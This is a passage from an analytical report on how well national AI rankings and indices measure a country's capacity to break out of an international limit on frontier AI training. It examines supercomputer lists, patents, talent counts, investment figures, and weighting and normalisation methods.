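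Measuring intensity is useful for some purposes, such as comparing the policies of small countries, and without it the largest economies would lead almost every ranking. Singapore may also have more chips than its size suggests, but its third place is no substitute for an estimate of its chip stock.

### Indices of readiness to adopt AI

Other rankings focus on whether countries are prepared to use AI. Puerta Pereira classifies the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s AI Preparedness Index and the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights as measures of demand, Stanford's tool as a measure of supply, and the Global AI Index as a measure of both. The table also includes a newer index from WITSA, an international alliance of technology industry associations.

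| Index | Question it addresses | Coverage | How it combines its parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Index (The Observer, 2025) | Which countries lead in investing in, developing and using AI? | 93 countries | Weighted sum of seven sub-pillars |
| AI Preparedness Index (IMF) | How well prepared is a country to adopt AI? | 174 countries | Simple average of four dimensions |
| Government AI Readiness Index (Oxford Insights, 2025) | How ready is a government to use AI in its policymaking and public services? | 195 countries | 69 indicators in 14 dimensions and six pillars |
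| Global AI Index (WITSA, 2026) | How developed is an economy's AI ecosystem? | 128 economies | Seven pillar scores combined into one |

The IMF scores countries on digital infrastructure, human capital, technological innovation and legal frameworks because these are likely to matter for smooth AI adoption. The four dimensions count equally, so the two indicators for legal frameworks together have as much influence as the eleven for digital infrastructure. Those eleven include fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the postal service. Such measures are sensible for judging whether businesses and households can use online services, but no indicator in the index counts chips, data centres or supercomputers.

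The 2024 edition of Oxford Insights' readiness index counted supercomputers as one of five indicators in the infrastructure dimension, which was one of three dimensions in one of three pillars. Indicators within a dimension, dimensions within a pillar, and the pillars themselves had equal weight, so the effective weight of supercomputers was 1/5 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 2.2 percent. Having a national AI strategy was the only indicator in one of the government pillar's four dimensions, so its effective weight was 1/4 × 1/3, or 8.3 percent. A government that plans to use AI in public services may well benefit more from a strategy than from a supercomputer, but a country about to leave an agreement on AI training would benefit more from the supercomputer.

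These weights apply only to 2024, since Oxford Insights reorganised the index in 2025. It now has a separate pillar for AI infrastructure, alongside policy capacity, governance, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The overall score still concerns governments' use of AI.

The WITSA index is easy to confuse with The Observer's because both are called the Global AI Index and have seven main parts, but they have different publishers, data and scores. WITSA (2026) calls its overall result the Ecosystem Development Score, which runs from 0 to 100, and closed its dataset on 14 August 2026. Anyone who cites a country's place in the "Global AI Index" should name the publisher as well as the year, especially since a search for a 2026 edition of The Observer's ranking could easily turn up WITSA's instead.

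The technology index from Harvard's Belfer Center compares countries in strategically important technologies, including AI and semiconductors. It scores computing power separately, so a negotiator could use that score without mixing hardware with publications or public opinion. The negotiator would still have to convert the score into a number of chips before using it to estimate breakout time.

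## What the indicators count and what training a frontier model requires

The rankings rely on figures that are easy to collect, such as counts of supercomputers, journal articles, LinkedIn profiles and investment rounds. Some of these track breakout capacity fairly closely and others hardly at all. Of the two main rankings, Stanford's tool is easier to check because it defines every indicator, but the Global AI Index covers many of the same subjects.

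### Supercomputers on the Top500 list

Both computing indicators in Stanford's tool come from the Top500, a list of the world's fastest known supercomputers that appears twice a year. One indicator counts a country's machines on the list and the other records their performance. Owners measure their own results and submit them voluntarily.

The Top500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Climate models and weapons simulations often need that precision, whereas language models train well with 16 bits or fewer. Chip designers have responded to the demand for AI by giving up some 64-bit speed. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second and its successor, the B200, at about 40 trillion, although the B200 is more than twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. If a country swapped its H100s for the same number of B200s, it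 would gain a lot of training capacity, but its machines would rank lower on the Top500.

A bigger problem is that submission is voluntary. In November 2023, Microsoft's Eagle, a machine with 14,400 H100s, came third on the list at 561 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had about 100,000 H100s by late 2024, yet it had not appeared on the list by mid-2025. At Eagle's speed per chip, Colossus would have scored around 3,900 petaflops, more than twice the score of El Capitan, the US government machine that led the list in November 2024. Companies probably see little reason to submit, because running the benchmark takes thousands of chips away from paying work and competitors can infer the cluster's size from the result.

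These gaps raise other countries' scores without lowering the American one. The tool gives the leading country 100 whatever its raw figure and scores the others relative to it, so omitting the largest American clusters makes other countries' machines count for more.

China lowers its own score by not submitting some of its supercomputers to the Top500 list. It had 226 machines on the list in June 2020, more than any other country, but only 63 in November 2024. Over that period the United States placed more Chinese supercomputing centres under export controls, which gave the centres good reason not to disclose what they had built or which chips they had used. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, has said that China has machines capable of 10^18 operations a second that it does not submit. The list therefore suggests a decline in Chinese supercomputing that almost certainly did not happen.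 A state planning to break an agreement could likewise stop submitting its machines without breaking any rule.

Unlike a simple chip count, a Top500 benchmark result does show that the chips work together as one machine, which chips scattered over many server rooms might not do. The list also identifies public machines that a government could take over within days. Germany's JUPITER, for example, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. At the speeds assumed in the earlier examples, it would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about 29 hours. A run the size of Grok 4's would take it about 20 months. A negotiator working on a very low limit could therefore use the Top500 to find some of the states able to exceed it, but the private clusters missing from the list would matter far more for a limit near the frontier.

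### Internet speed and data-centre counts

The tool measures internet speed by a country's median download speed. Fattorini and colleagues reason that countries with faster and more reliable connections can process real-time data more quickly, and they mention very fast internet as a strength of the United Arab Emirates. Download speed matters to people using AI services. During a training run, however, the chips exchange data over fibre-optic cables and specialised networks such as InfiniBand, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains. Household broadband speed does not affect this exchange. At most, a country that is good at laying fibre might find it easier to link several data centres for one run.

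Adding the available count of data centres to the tool would create new errors. The United States is far ahead on this count, but Germany had 529 data centres in 2025, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449. The tool would therefore rank China behind Germany and the United Kingdom on this measure, even though Chinese data centres use more electricity than those in all of Europe and are second only to American ones, according to International Energy Agency figures in the same report.

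Stanford HAI cautions that the count of data centers does not capture their size, computing capacity or how heavily their owners use them. A small server room and a campus with 100,000 AI chips each count as one. Electricity consumption would be a better indicator, since chips cannot run without power and large loads are hard to hide from a grid operator, but it would still include a lot of ordinary web hosting and data storage.

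### What the semiconductor-export indicator covers

The remaining infrastructure indicator is semiconductor exports. Its default weight equals that of supercomputer performance, so it matters which goods it covers.

Customs authorities give each type of traded good a numerical code. Fattorini and colleagues don't state a code for their indicator, "Parts Semiconductor Devices Exports", but they describe it as exports of "electrical apparatus parts", including diodes, transistors and photosensitive semiconductor devices. The name and description closely resemble the entry for code 854190 in the UN Statistics Division's customs classification, *HS, 2012*, which reads "parts for diodes, transistors and similar semiconductor devices and photosensitive semiconductor devices". If that is the right code, the indicator covers only components of these devices and leaves out finished ones, even diodes.

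The team may instead have used the whole of heading 8541, which includes 854190. The World Customs Organization's *Harmonized System* puts photovoltaic cells in that heading, along with light-emitting diodes, so finished solar cells would count towards the score. China, which makes most of the world's solar panels, would then score very well.

Neither reading includes processors or memory, which are integrated circuits and have a separate heading, 8542. Complete AI servers usually come under a heading for computers. The indicator therefore leaves out the chips that train AI models and may include solar panels.

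Choosing the right code would fix only part of the problem, because a country that made AI chips and exported none would score zero despite being in an excellent position to break out. Exports of semiconductor parts do show that a country has an electronics industry, with engineers and suppliers who could help it build a chip industry over a decade or so. That might matter for a long-term agreement, but it has little bearing on a breakout within a year or two.

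The mistake did not affect the published ranking for 2023, which left the indicator out. The newest edition may have dropped the indicator too. According to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, the 2025 edition uses 23 indicators instead of 42. The outlet doesn't list them, and its count may be wrong, since it says the data run through 2025, a year later than Stanford says.

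### Taiwan

Taiwan is the hardest country to place in any ranking of AI capacity, because its main asset is making chips that other countries use. Stanford's tool avoids this difficulty by leaving Taiwan out, although it includes Estonia, Malaysia and four other countries with too little data.

The Global AI Index ranks Taiwan 16th of 93 in its sixth edition, up five places from the year before. According to Taiwan News, Taiwan ranked seventh on infrastructure, eighth on government strategy and 15th on operating environment, but 27th on development, 30th on commercial ventures and 33rd on talent. If the weights resemble those of 2023, talent and commercial ventures together count for more than three times as much as infrastructure, which helps explain Taiwan's modest overall rank.

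The low ranks seem informative. Chiou Chyou-huey, who heads Taiwan's Industrial Development Administration, agrees that the island is badly short of high-level AI specialists and mostly uses AI tools instead of creating new technology. If Taiwan's government decided to train a frontier model, it would find few people on the island who had done anything similar.

The index is worse at accounting for Taiwan's factories. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power grew from 6.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 17.1 million a year later. Although TSMC began to operate in the United States in 2025, most of the new chips must have come from its factories in Taiwan. An increase of about ten million in a year is roughly 200,000 a week, so TSMC produced as much AI computing power about every four days as Colossus had with its first 100,000 H100s.

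Taiwan could not just keep those chips and start training. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. If these suppliers stopped deliveries, production would probably halt once stocks ran out. Nvidia and other foreign companies own the chip designs. Taiwan would also need facilities to house and power the chips, and these could take months to build.

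A state that can divert finished processors from its own factories can break out faster than one that has to smuggle them in. How much faster depends on how many chips are in its factories and warehouses at the time, and on how quickly other countries react. Readers cannot infer any of this from a rank of 16th. An agreement could address diversion more directly by monitoring the factories' output, as Scher and colleagues propose.

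### Papers

China produces the most research, but whether it leads in research overall depends on the measure. The table compares China with the United States on several figures from Stanford HAI.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
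| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of later patents' citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |

The first two rows are rough because they cover only publications in English, and 39 percent of the publications in 2024 had no known country. Still, the pattern is fairly consistent. China's advantage is largest on measures that count everything, and the United States leads on measures meant to identify influential work.

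India shows how much a country's AI publication record can differ from its record in training models. In Fattorini and colleagues' data for 2023, it ranked first in citations of AI conference papers and third in AI journal articles. In 2024 it produced slightly more AI publications than the United States. But it is missing from a chart of notable models by selected countries in 2025, which includes several countries with only one model.

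The difference has a lot to do with who writes papers and who trains models. Universities wrote 68 percent of AI publications in 2024 and companies wrote 11 percent, but companies trained 92 percent of the 95 notable models of 2025, and only one came from academia alone. Subject matter also plays a part. Of the roughly 258,000 publications in 2024, about 34,000 dealt with generative AI, the field that includes large language models, compared with 118,000 on computer vision. A country's publication count gives a paper on reading X-rays the same weight as one on training a language model across thousands of chips.

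Frontier companies have also become more secretive. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of some of their largest models. Another state would most want to know these details, but a country's publication count rises only if its companies publish such knowledge.

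The fall in the number of industry papers among the 100 most cited, from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, may exaggerate the trend. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024 and Microsoft to five, so the figure of six evidently leaves out papers that companies wrote with universities. The companies still publish influential work, although they seem to do less of it alone.

Papers may still show a reserve of trained researchers. Someone who has published on neural networks can probably learn to work on a large training run much faster than someone who has not, and a government could recruit such people in an emergency. China offers some evidence for this, since research groups there have become teams that train large models. Tsinghua University has contributed to 26 notable models over the past decade, as many as Stanford University, and Z.ai, a company that grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory,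 released three in 2025.

But this took years, along with money and chips, so publications are more useful for judging what a country could do in five years than in six months. They would be more useful if a ranking covered only work on large-scale training and counted active authors instead of papers, since one prolific group can write dozens of papers a year.

### Patents and shared code

AI patent totals vary a good deal by source, although patents look like a more practical measure than papers because companies apply for them on things they hope to sell. Fattorini and colleagues found that China received nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States in 2023. The 2026 report, which uses a different database, gives a figure of about six times as many in 2024. One more year cannot explain all of that difference, so the two databases probably use different definitions of an AI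 patent.

Chinese patents are also less likely to be cited by later patents. About 44 percent had no such citations ten years after publication, compared with 19 percent of American patents. Citations are an imperfect measure of value too, because inventors everywhere tend to cite patents from their own country.

An AI patent may have little to do with training AI. Denmark's AI patents are concentrated in wind power and other energy technology, so they may reflect a strong turbine industry more than an ability to build language models. Of the three typical patents that Stanford HAI describes in detail, only the Chinese one, which uses machine learning to allocate computing resources among the services in a cluster, resembles the work of running a large training job. An American patent covers maps of natural hazards, and the third covers a virtual-reality headset. The methods that matter most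 for a frontier model are probably not patented, because a patent application has to publish the method, and a company can protect it better by keeping it secret.

Patents do at least show that a country has firms that invest in applied research and expect to profit from it. South Korea has the most AI patents per person and ranked third in the number of notable models in 2025. But Luxembourg has the second most patents per person, and it is very unlikely to train a frontier model soon.

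Stanford's 2024 tool also counts AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and the stars that users give to projects they like. Shared code reflects practical skill more directly than a journal article does, and some of it is software for training models. But most of the 5.6 million AI projects on the site are personal or experimental. Only about 207,000, fewer than one in 25, have ten stars or more. Many Chinese programmers use domestic sites such as Gitee instead, so the figures also understate China's activity.

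### People

A negotiator would want to know how many people in a country could help train a frontier model. Stanford's 2024 tool does not count AI workers, and all of its labour-market indicators are rates. AI talent concentration, for example, is the share of a country's LinkedIn members who list AI skills or work in AI jobs. Skill penetration compares how common AI skills are in a country with the world average for similar occupations. The migration indicator gives the net movement of AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members.

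LinkedIn is more popular in some countries than in others, so a raw count of members with AI skills would partly measure how widely the site is used. Dividing that count by total membership to get a rate removes much of this effect, but not all of it, because people who join LinkedIn may differ from those who don't. Fattorini and colleagues warn that uneven coverage may influence the results.

LinkedIn coverage is worst for countries a negotiator might most need to assess, such as Russia and China. Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016, and the company closed its last Chinese job-search app in 2023. That year, the tool had LinkedIn data for only 69 percent of its countries, so the team reduced the weights of the LinkedIn indicators.

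Stanford HAI now publishes headcounts from the data company Zeki, which identifies people from their research papers, datasets and models. The table gives some of the headcounts for 2025, with the rate for comparison.

| Country | Top AI authors and inventors | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 65 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 50 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 76 |
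| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 110 |

Switzerland has the highest rate but fewer than a twentieth as many of these people as the United States. The data do not cover China, a serious omission for any agreement on AI.

Even an accurate headcount would miss most of what training a frontier model requires. A few hundred people who work together, with enough chips and a budget, can matter more than tens of thousands who have never trained a large model. South Korea has 5,960 authors and inventors by this measure, about an eighth as many as Germany, yet it produced five notable models in 2025, four of them from one company's laboratory, LG AI Research. All of Europe produced two, apparently one French and one British.

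The same concentration appears worldwide. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 notable models in 2025. Many notable models are also much smaller than frontier models, so the teams with experience of the largest training runs must be fewer than the organisations that released a model. The American total alone is well above Scher and colleagues' guess at how many people in total could contribute to frontier research, so most people in the table probably could not do this work without further training.

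India again shows the difference between a broad workforce and a frontier team. It ranks second on talent in Stanford's 2025 edition, and its 50,460 authors and inventors are the second-largest group in Zeki's data. A government could recruit from that group for many jobs in a training project, such as preparing data and writing software. But India had the largest net outflow of the 21 countries with migration figures in 2025. Some of its most experienced people presumably work for American laboratories, and a breakout attempt would depend on whether they came home.

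Migration is the most relevant of the LinkedIn subjects because experience of large training runs moves with the people who have it. It can also change quickly. The net inflow of AI authors and inventors to the United States peaked in 2022 and had fallen by more than 90 percent by 2025. But a rate per 10,000 LinkedIn members would barely change with the most important moves. If 20 senior engineers left a frontier laboratory for a state-backed project abroad, breakout time in their new country might fall by months. A negotiator could learn more from an intelligence service that tracked a few hundred named people.

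### Investment

Money is worth counting because a state or company with enough of it can buy chips, build data centres and hire experienced staff. Five indicators in Stanford's economy pillar cover investment, with a combined effective weight of about 15 percent, well above that of the two supercomputer indicators. The most important is private investment, which the tool defines as the money AI startups in a country received during the year. In 2023 they received $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China, a ratio of almost nine to one.

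For companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the figure is probably some guide to training, because they have raised billions from investors and spent much of it on computing. But the definition leaves out money that large companies invest in their own operations. Google has produced more notable models than any other organisation since 2014, and it designs its own AI chips. None of its spending on data centres counts as startup investment, because the money did not come from venture investors.

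The omission of internal funding matters at least as much in China. Alibaba released more notable models in 2025 than any other Chinese organisation, and it too funds them from its own business. DeepSeek released four. Its founder, the hedge fund High-Flyer, paid for its early models without outside investors, so a count of funding rounds would have shown almost nothing while DeepSeek was building one of China's strongest teams.

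Capital spending gives a better idea of the sums involved. In January 2025, Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year, more than half of it in the United States. The total is more than all American AI startups received in 2023. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is nearly $18 billion a year, more than twice what all Chinese AI startups received in 2023.

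By these figures, Microsoft spent between four and five times as much per year as Alibaba. One company from each country is not a representative sample, and the figures cover different years, but the comparison suggests that startup funding may exaggerate the American lead in money for computing.

The indicators also leave out much state funding. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that their policy pillar has no figures for government budgets dedicated to AI. In 2024, China set up the third round of its national semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). That is six times the private investment the tool credits to China for one year, and the fund does not invest mainly in AI startups. A government preparing to leave an agreement would probably pay for the work itself, so it could greatly raise its breakout capacity without changing the investment indicators.

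Investment is also a yearly flow, whereas a training run needs a stock of chips. Two countries with the same investment this year could have very different stocks if one had been buying chips for longer. The stock also changes fast. Stanford HAI estimates that the world had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 17.1 million two years later. More than 90 percent of the computing power at the end of 2025 was therefore less than two years old, and investment figures for 2023 would leave out the spending that paid for it.

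Money also buys different amounts of computing in different places. American export controls prevent Chinese companies from legally buying Nvidia's best chips, so another billion dollars may add much less capacity in China than in a country with unrestricted access. A startup in Paris can also raise money in France and spend it on rented chips in Texas. Its funding raises France's score, but if France left an agreement, the American government could cut off the startup's access to those chips.

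## How averaging and rescaling hide a shortage of chips

Stanford's tool could still hide a large difference in chips between countries even if its two supercomputer indicators counted every AI chip, including secret ones, and all its other figures were accurate. This is because the tool rescales the figures and then averages them.

### Making up for missing chips

In a weighted average, a high score on one input makes up for a low score on another, which statisticians call compensability. Infrastructure supplies 17.14 of the 100 points available under Stanford's 2024 weights, so a country with zero on the whole pillar could still score up to 82.86. That is higher than the 70.06 that put the United States first for 2023.

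Suppose the United States had lost all its supercomputers in 2023 and nothing else had changed. The two supercomputer indicators were worth about 12 points that year, so the American score would have dropped to 58 at worst. China would probably have led both indicators, but it could have gained at most 12 points, for a total of about 52. The United States would still have ranked first, even though it had no supercomputers left to train a model on.

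The weights in an average determine how much a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on another. Under the default weights, a country that leads on both supercomputer indicators gets 8.80 points for them. A country with no supercomputers could get almost exactly the same number by having a national AI strategy and passing more AI laws than any other country. Inside the infrastructure pillar, fast internet also makes up for missing computers. In 2023 the country with the fastest connections earned about 5 points for them, while a country with a tenth of the leader's supercomputers, by number and by performance, earned about 1.2 for those. The Global AI Index adds up its parts in the same way. Under its 2023 weights, a country with no infrastructure could still get 89 percent of the available points.

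Other formulas would penalise a shortage more heavily. A geometric mean multiplies the pillar scores instead of adding them, so a zero on one pillar makes the total zero. A country with 1 on infrastructure and 100 on everything else would score 83 with Stanford's formula, 45 with a geometric mean using the same weights, and 1 if the total were the lowest pillar score. Using the lowest score comes closest to how a training run works, because chips, power and skilled people are all necessary, although better methods can replace some of the chips. But neither formula would suit the present pillars, because a country with 100,000 chips could score near zero if its social media posts about AI were negative.

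A Chinese ranking, the Global AI Innovation Index, offers a real case of compensation. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body, publishes it with Peking University, and it covers 46 countries with 41 indicators. According to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (Liu, 2026), the American lead over China shrank from 22.02 points in 2023 to 19.96 in 2024 and 17.95 in 2025. China narrowed the gap by more than ten points on each of several indicators, including patents per person, influential machine learning models and open-source activity.

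Yet the institute's Li Xiuquan says that China still has a smaller stock of AI computing power than the United States and is weak in high-performance computing. The report also puts the United States far ahead in both the size and growth rate of its AI clusters. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that China was catching up and could easily miss this gap. Some of the narrowing may still matter for breakout, because by the institute's own measure, leading Chinese models get about 30 percent more capability from each unit of training computation than American ones. That would partly offset a shortage of chips.

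### Tenfold differences that almost disappear

Min-max normalisation, which gives the leading country 100 and the last country 0, is reasonable when the figures are fairly close. But when one country has a hundred or a thousand times as much as another, every country except the leader and its nearest rivals scores close to zero.

The table assumes that the leader has a million chips and the last country none, and that the supercomputer performance indicator measures chips perfectly. The training times use the chip speeds from the earlier examples and exclude preparation time.

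| Chips | Points in the final score | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 4.63 | 42 minutes | 2 weeks |
| 100,000 | 0.46 | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 29 days | 40 years |

The countries with 10,000 and 1,000 chips have 1 percent and 0.1 percent of the leader's capacity. Their final scores differ by 0.04 points, or about 0.06 with the 2023 weights. If an agreement set its limit at 10^24 FLOP, the first country could finish a forbidden run in three days, perhaps before anyone noticed. The second would need about a month, which would give inspectors more time to catch it. The second country could close the 0.04-point gap by raising its internet speed by about 1 percent of the difference between the slowest and fastest countries. Adopting a national strategy would add 4.40 points, about a hundred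 times the gap.

Rescaling also hides changes in the absolute level. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power grew by a factor of about two and a half during 2025. If every country's stock had grown at that rate, all the training times in the table would have fallen by about 60 percent, but no country's score would have changed. If only the leader's stock grew, every other country would lose points even though its own training time stayed the same. A negotiator who watched the scores could miss a general shortening of breakout times, or wrongly believe that a country had become less capable.

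A logarithmic scale would deal with the first problem, because it gives every tenfold increase the same number of points. Dubey and Chakraborty, at India's National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP), use one for patents and venture capital in their AI Composite Index, since a few countries have far more of both than the rest. On a logarithmic scale running from 100 chips to a million, going from 1,000 to 10,000 would add 1.16 points to a Stanford score instead of 0.04. A strategy document would still add almost four times as much.

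### Medians in place of missing data

Many figures are missing, and the countries with the largest gaps include some that a negotiator would most want to assess. Fattorini and colleagues fill the gaps with medians because this is simple and less likely to introduce bias than more complex estimates. Their coverage tables give the share of indicators available for each country and the share of countries with data for each indicator. The tables don't show which indicators each country lacks, so readers have to infer this.

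Russia had data for 23 of the 42 indicators in 2023, ten fewer than the year before. The five indicators on investment and new companies each covered two fewer countries that year, and Russia and Saudi Arabia are the only countries whose overall coverage fell by that much. Russia has also blocked LinkedIn, which supplies the remaining weighted indicators in the economy pillar. If Russia lacked all of these indicators, its score for that pillar, which counts for 22.86 percent of the total, consisted entirely of other countries' medians.

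The medians probably distort Russia's score in both directions. The median country's private AI investment is tiny compared with the American figure, so Russia would get almost no points for investment, however much its companies had received. For rates, such as the share of workers with AI skills, the median is likely to be nearer the middle of the scale, so Russia would get a moderate score for skills whether or not its workers had them.

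China had data for 35 of the 42 indicators. One of the missing seven was semiconductor exports, for which no country had 2023 data. The other six were probably the tool's five LinkedIn indicators and its job-postings indicator, since these had low coverage and LinkedIn has largely left China. The job-postings indicator has no weight, but the five LinkedIn indicators make up 10.48 percent of the score.

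China's second place doesn't depend on those medians. Even with zero for all five figures, it would have scored at least 29.69, ahead of the United Kingdom's 27.21. Its second place in the Economic Competitiveness Index is less secure, because four of the five figures make up a third of that index and China led Luxembourg by only 0.84 points. If China's true figures for those four averaged 2.6 points below the medians, on a scale of 0 to 100, Luxembourg would have come second.

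The gaps in the supercomputer data could affect the order of countries more directly. Only 27 of the 36 countries had figures for 2023, and Fattorini and colleagues don't explain whether the other nine simply had no machine on the Top500. If they had none, the tool treats a country without a listed supercomputer as if it had a typical one. The nine would then outscore the 13 countries whose listed machines fall below the median. The difference in points would be small, but a breakout estimate would need the reverse order.

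A range would suit this purpose better than a median. If Russia lacked only the economy figures and the LinkedIn figure on gender balance, its true score could lie anywhere in a band almost 26 points wide, while only nine points separated third and tenth place in 2023. Fattorini and colleagues suggest later letting users test other ways of filling gaps, which would at least make this uncertainty visible. The team also hopes the tool will encourage countries to collect better AI data, according to Stanford HAI. But a government planning to break an agreement would have good reason not to collect such data.

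### Different editions, different ranks

The November 2024 edition of Stanford's tool ranked the United Kingdom third and India fourth for 2023. Fattorini and colleagues described the two as a fairly stable middle tier, below the United States and China and above a group of countries that often swapped places. Daily Excelsior reports that the next edition, a year later, ranked them sixth and seventh for 2023.

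India rose from fourth place to third between the two editions as published. Daily Excelsior describes a notable leap from seventh to third, which starts from India's revised rank in the earlier edition. Stanford's change to how it calculated the ranking lowered India by three places, and the new year's data raised it by four. The United Kingdom also lost three places through the revision, then regained one. For both countries, the revision affected their rank about as much as a year of developments in AI, or more.

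The most likely cause is the new set of indicators, which no longer gives education its own pillar. In the old edition, the United Kingdom got 5.3 points for leading on AI study programmes and mentions of AI in parliament. Without them, it would have had about 21.9 points, enough for sixth place if the other scores had stayed the same. That fits the revised rank but doesn't prove that those two indicators were responsible. India's drop is harder to explain.

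Comparisons over longer periods have a similar weakness. Fattorini and colleagues report that the United States overtook China in 2018. But 16 of the 42 indicators, including all those in the responsible AI and public opinion pillars, had no data for any country in 2017. Part of the change since then may come from newly available data.

Countries also rank very differently in Stanford's tool than in the Global AI Index. The table uses the order that Infobae gives for Stanford's newer edition.

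| Country | Stanford, 2024 edition | Stanford, 2025 edition | Global AI Index, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| India | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | 8 | 19 (shared) |
| France | 6 | 13 | 5 |
| South Korea | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 7 |
| Singapore | 10 | 6 | 3 |

France and Germany each fell seven places between editions of Stanford's ranking. India is third in Stanford's latest edition, but the Global AI Index ranked it tenth in 2024 and 17th in 2025 (the table omits the 2025 edition). Someone who used ranks as a guide to breakout capacity would treat India as either the most capable country after the United States and China or a minor concern, depending on the ranking, even though India has the same chips in both cases.

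Rankings that agree on the order of countries still disagree about the gaps between them. China's score is 47 percent of the American score in Stanford's latest edition, 54 percent in the 2024 Global AI Index and 77 percent in the Chinese institute's index. A negotiator cannot work out from any of these percentages how much longer a training run would take in China.

Research on such disagreements seems scarce. Puerta Pereira compares how nine AI indices are built but deliberately leaves out their scores and ranks. Stanford plans to update its tool by the end of 2026 (Stanford HAI, *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report*, 2026), which may create more disagreement.

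### Changing the weights

Stanford's tool has a slider from 0 to 10 for the weight of every pillar and indicator, so a negotiator could set everything except supercomputer performance to zero. Other strengths would then no longer make up for missing computers, and a country with a tenth of the leader's performance would score about 10.

But the result would just be a table of listed supercomputers. The Top500 already publishes one, in units that users can convert into training time, and it includes Taiwan, which Stanford's tool leaves out. Stanford's version would use medians for the nine countries without data. It would still omit private clusters and undisclosed Chinese machines, which aren't in the tool's data.

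Adding other relevant indicators again allows a high score on one to offset a low score on another. If a user gave equal weight to supercomputer performance and notable models, a country that led on models but had no supercomputers would score 50, as would a country that led on supercomputers but had never produced a notable model. The first would need chips and the second would need experienced people, and their breakout times could differ by years. Users can change the weights with the sliders, but the tool still averages the indicators.

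Adjustable weights are useful in a negotiation because they show how easily an argument based on ranks could fail. Each government could choose weights that made its rival look more dangerous. The tool's table view seems more helpful because it shows the raw figures for up to four countries side by side. A negotiator can compare supercomputer figures there before the tool rescales them.

### Rankings that barely change

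Some rankings change little under different weights. Dubey and Chakraborty build their index from three inputs: AI patents per million people, AI venture capital as a share of GDP, and the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. They put these on a comparable scale and weight them equally. They then recalculate the ranking with principal component analysis, which derives weights from how the inputs vary together. The two rankings have a correlation above 0.99, and min-max scaling also gives similar results.

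This is a weaker test than the figure suggests. Dubey and Chakraborty report that the statistical method drew on the three inputs in balanced proportions, so its weights must have been close to equal. Two averages of the same inputs with nearly the same weights will almost always produce nearly the same ranking. Their full paper has not been published yet and may include harder tests. Campello and colleagues ran a tougher test on the Global AI Index, using random weights, and the United Kingdom fell three places.

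Robustness checks are still worth doing, because nobody should rely for anything on a ranking that changes completely when the weights change slightly. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares several ways of setting weights. Fattorini and colleagues say it stresses both robustness checks and a coherent theory of what the index is meant to measure. They say their tool follows this advice, but their paper reports no test of how the ranks change under other weights or other ways of filling gaps.

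A ranking that passes such a test can still measure the wrong thing for a particular purpose. Two of Dubey and Chakraborty's inputs are relative to population or GDP, and the third concerns readiness to adopt AI. These inputs suit their aim of tracking how AI spreads through economies. But none of them counts chips, so no choice of weights could turn the index into an estimate of breakout capacity. A country could buy 100,000 chips with government money and its score would hardly change.

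## Do high-ranked countries have the chips and the models?

Some readers already treat the rankings as measures of power. When Stanford's 2025 edition placed India third, The Hitavada's *India* (2025) presented the country as the world's third most competitive AI power. To infer a short breakout time from such a rank, a negotiator has to accept four premises:

- A country's rank follows its ability to train a frontier model.
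- Gaps in score follow differences in breakout time.
- The data are current.
- Governments cannot easily raise, lower or hide what the rankings count.

All four conditions have to hold. An otherwise accurate ranking of chip stocks would still mislead readers if its figures were three years old or if one government had hidden half its chips.

### Ranks, models and computing power

A country's notable models give some sign of whether it has people who can train large models, and its share of the world's AI computing power shows what hardware they might use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers and added up their performance by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has a newer estimate, from October 2026, of where AI chips have gone since 2022, based on customs records and domestic production figures.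 The table shows both estimates beside the countries' ranks.

| Country | Stanford rank, 2025 edition | Global AI Index rank, sixth edition | Notable models, 2025 | Share of AI supercomputer performance, March 2025 | Share of AI computing power since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 50 | about 75% | 72% |
| China | 2 | 2 | 30 | about 15% | about 10% |
| India | 3 | 17 | not listed | – | – |
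| South Korea | 4 | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 4 | 1 | marginal | – |
| Singapore | 6 | 3 | not listed | – | – |
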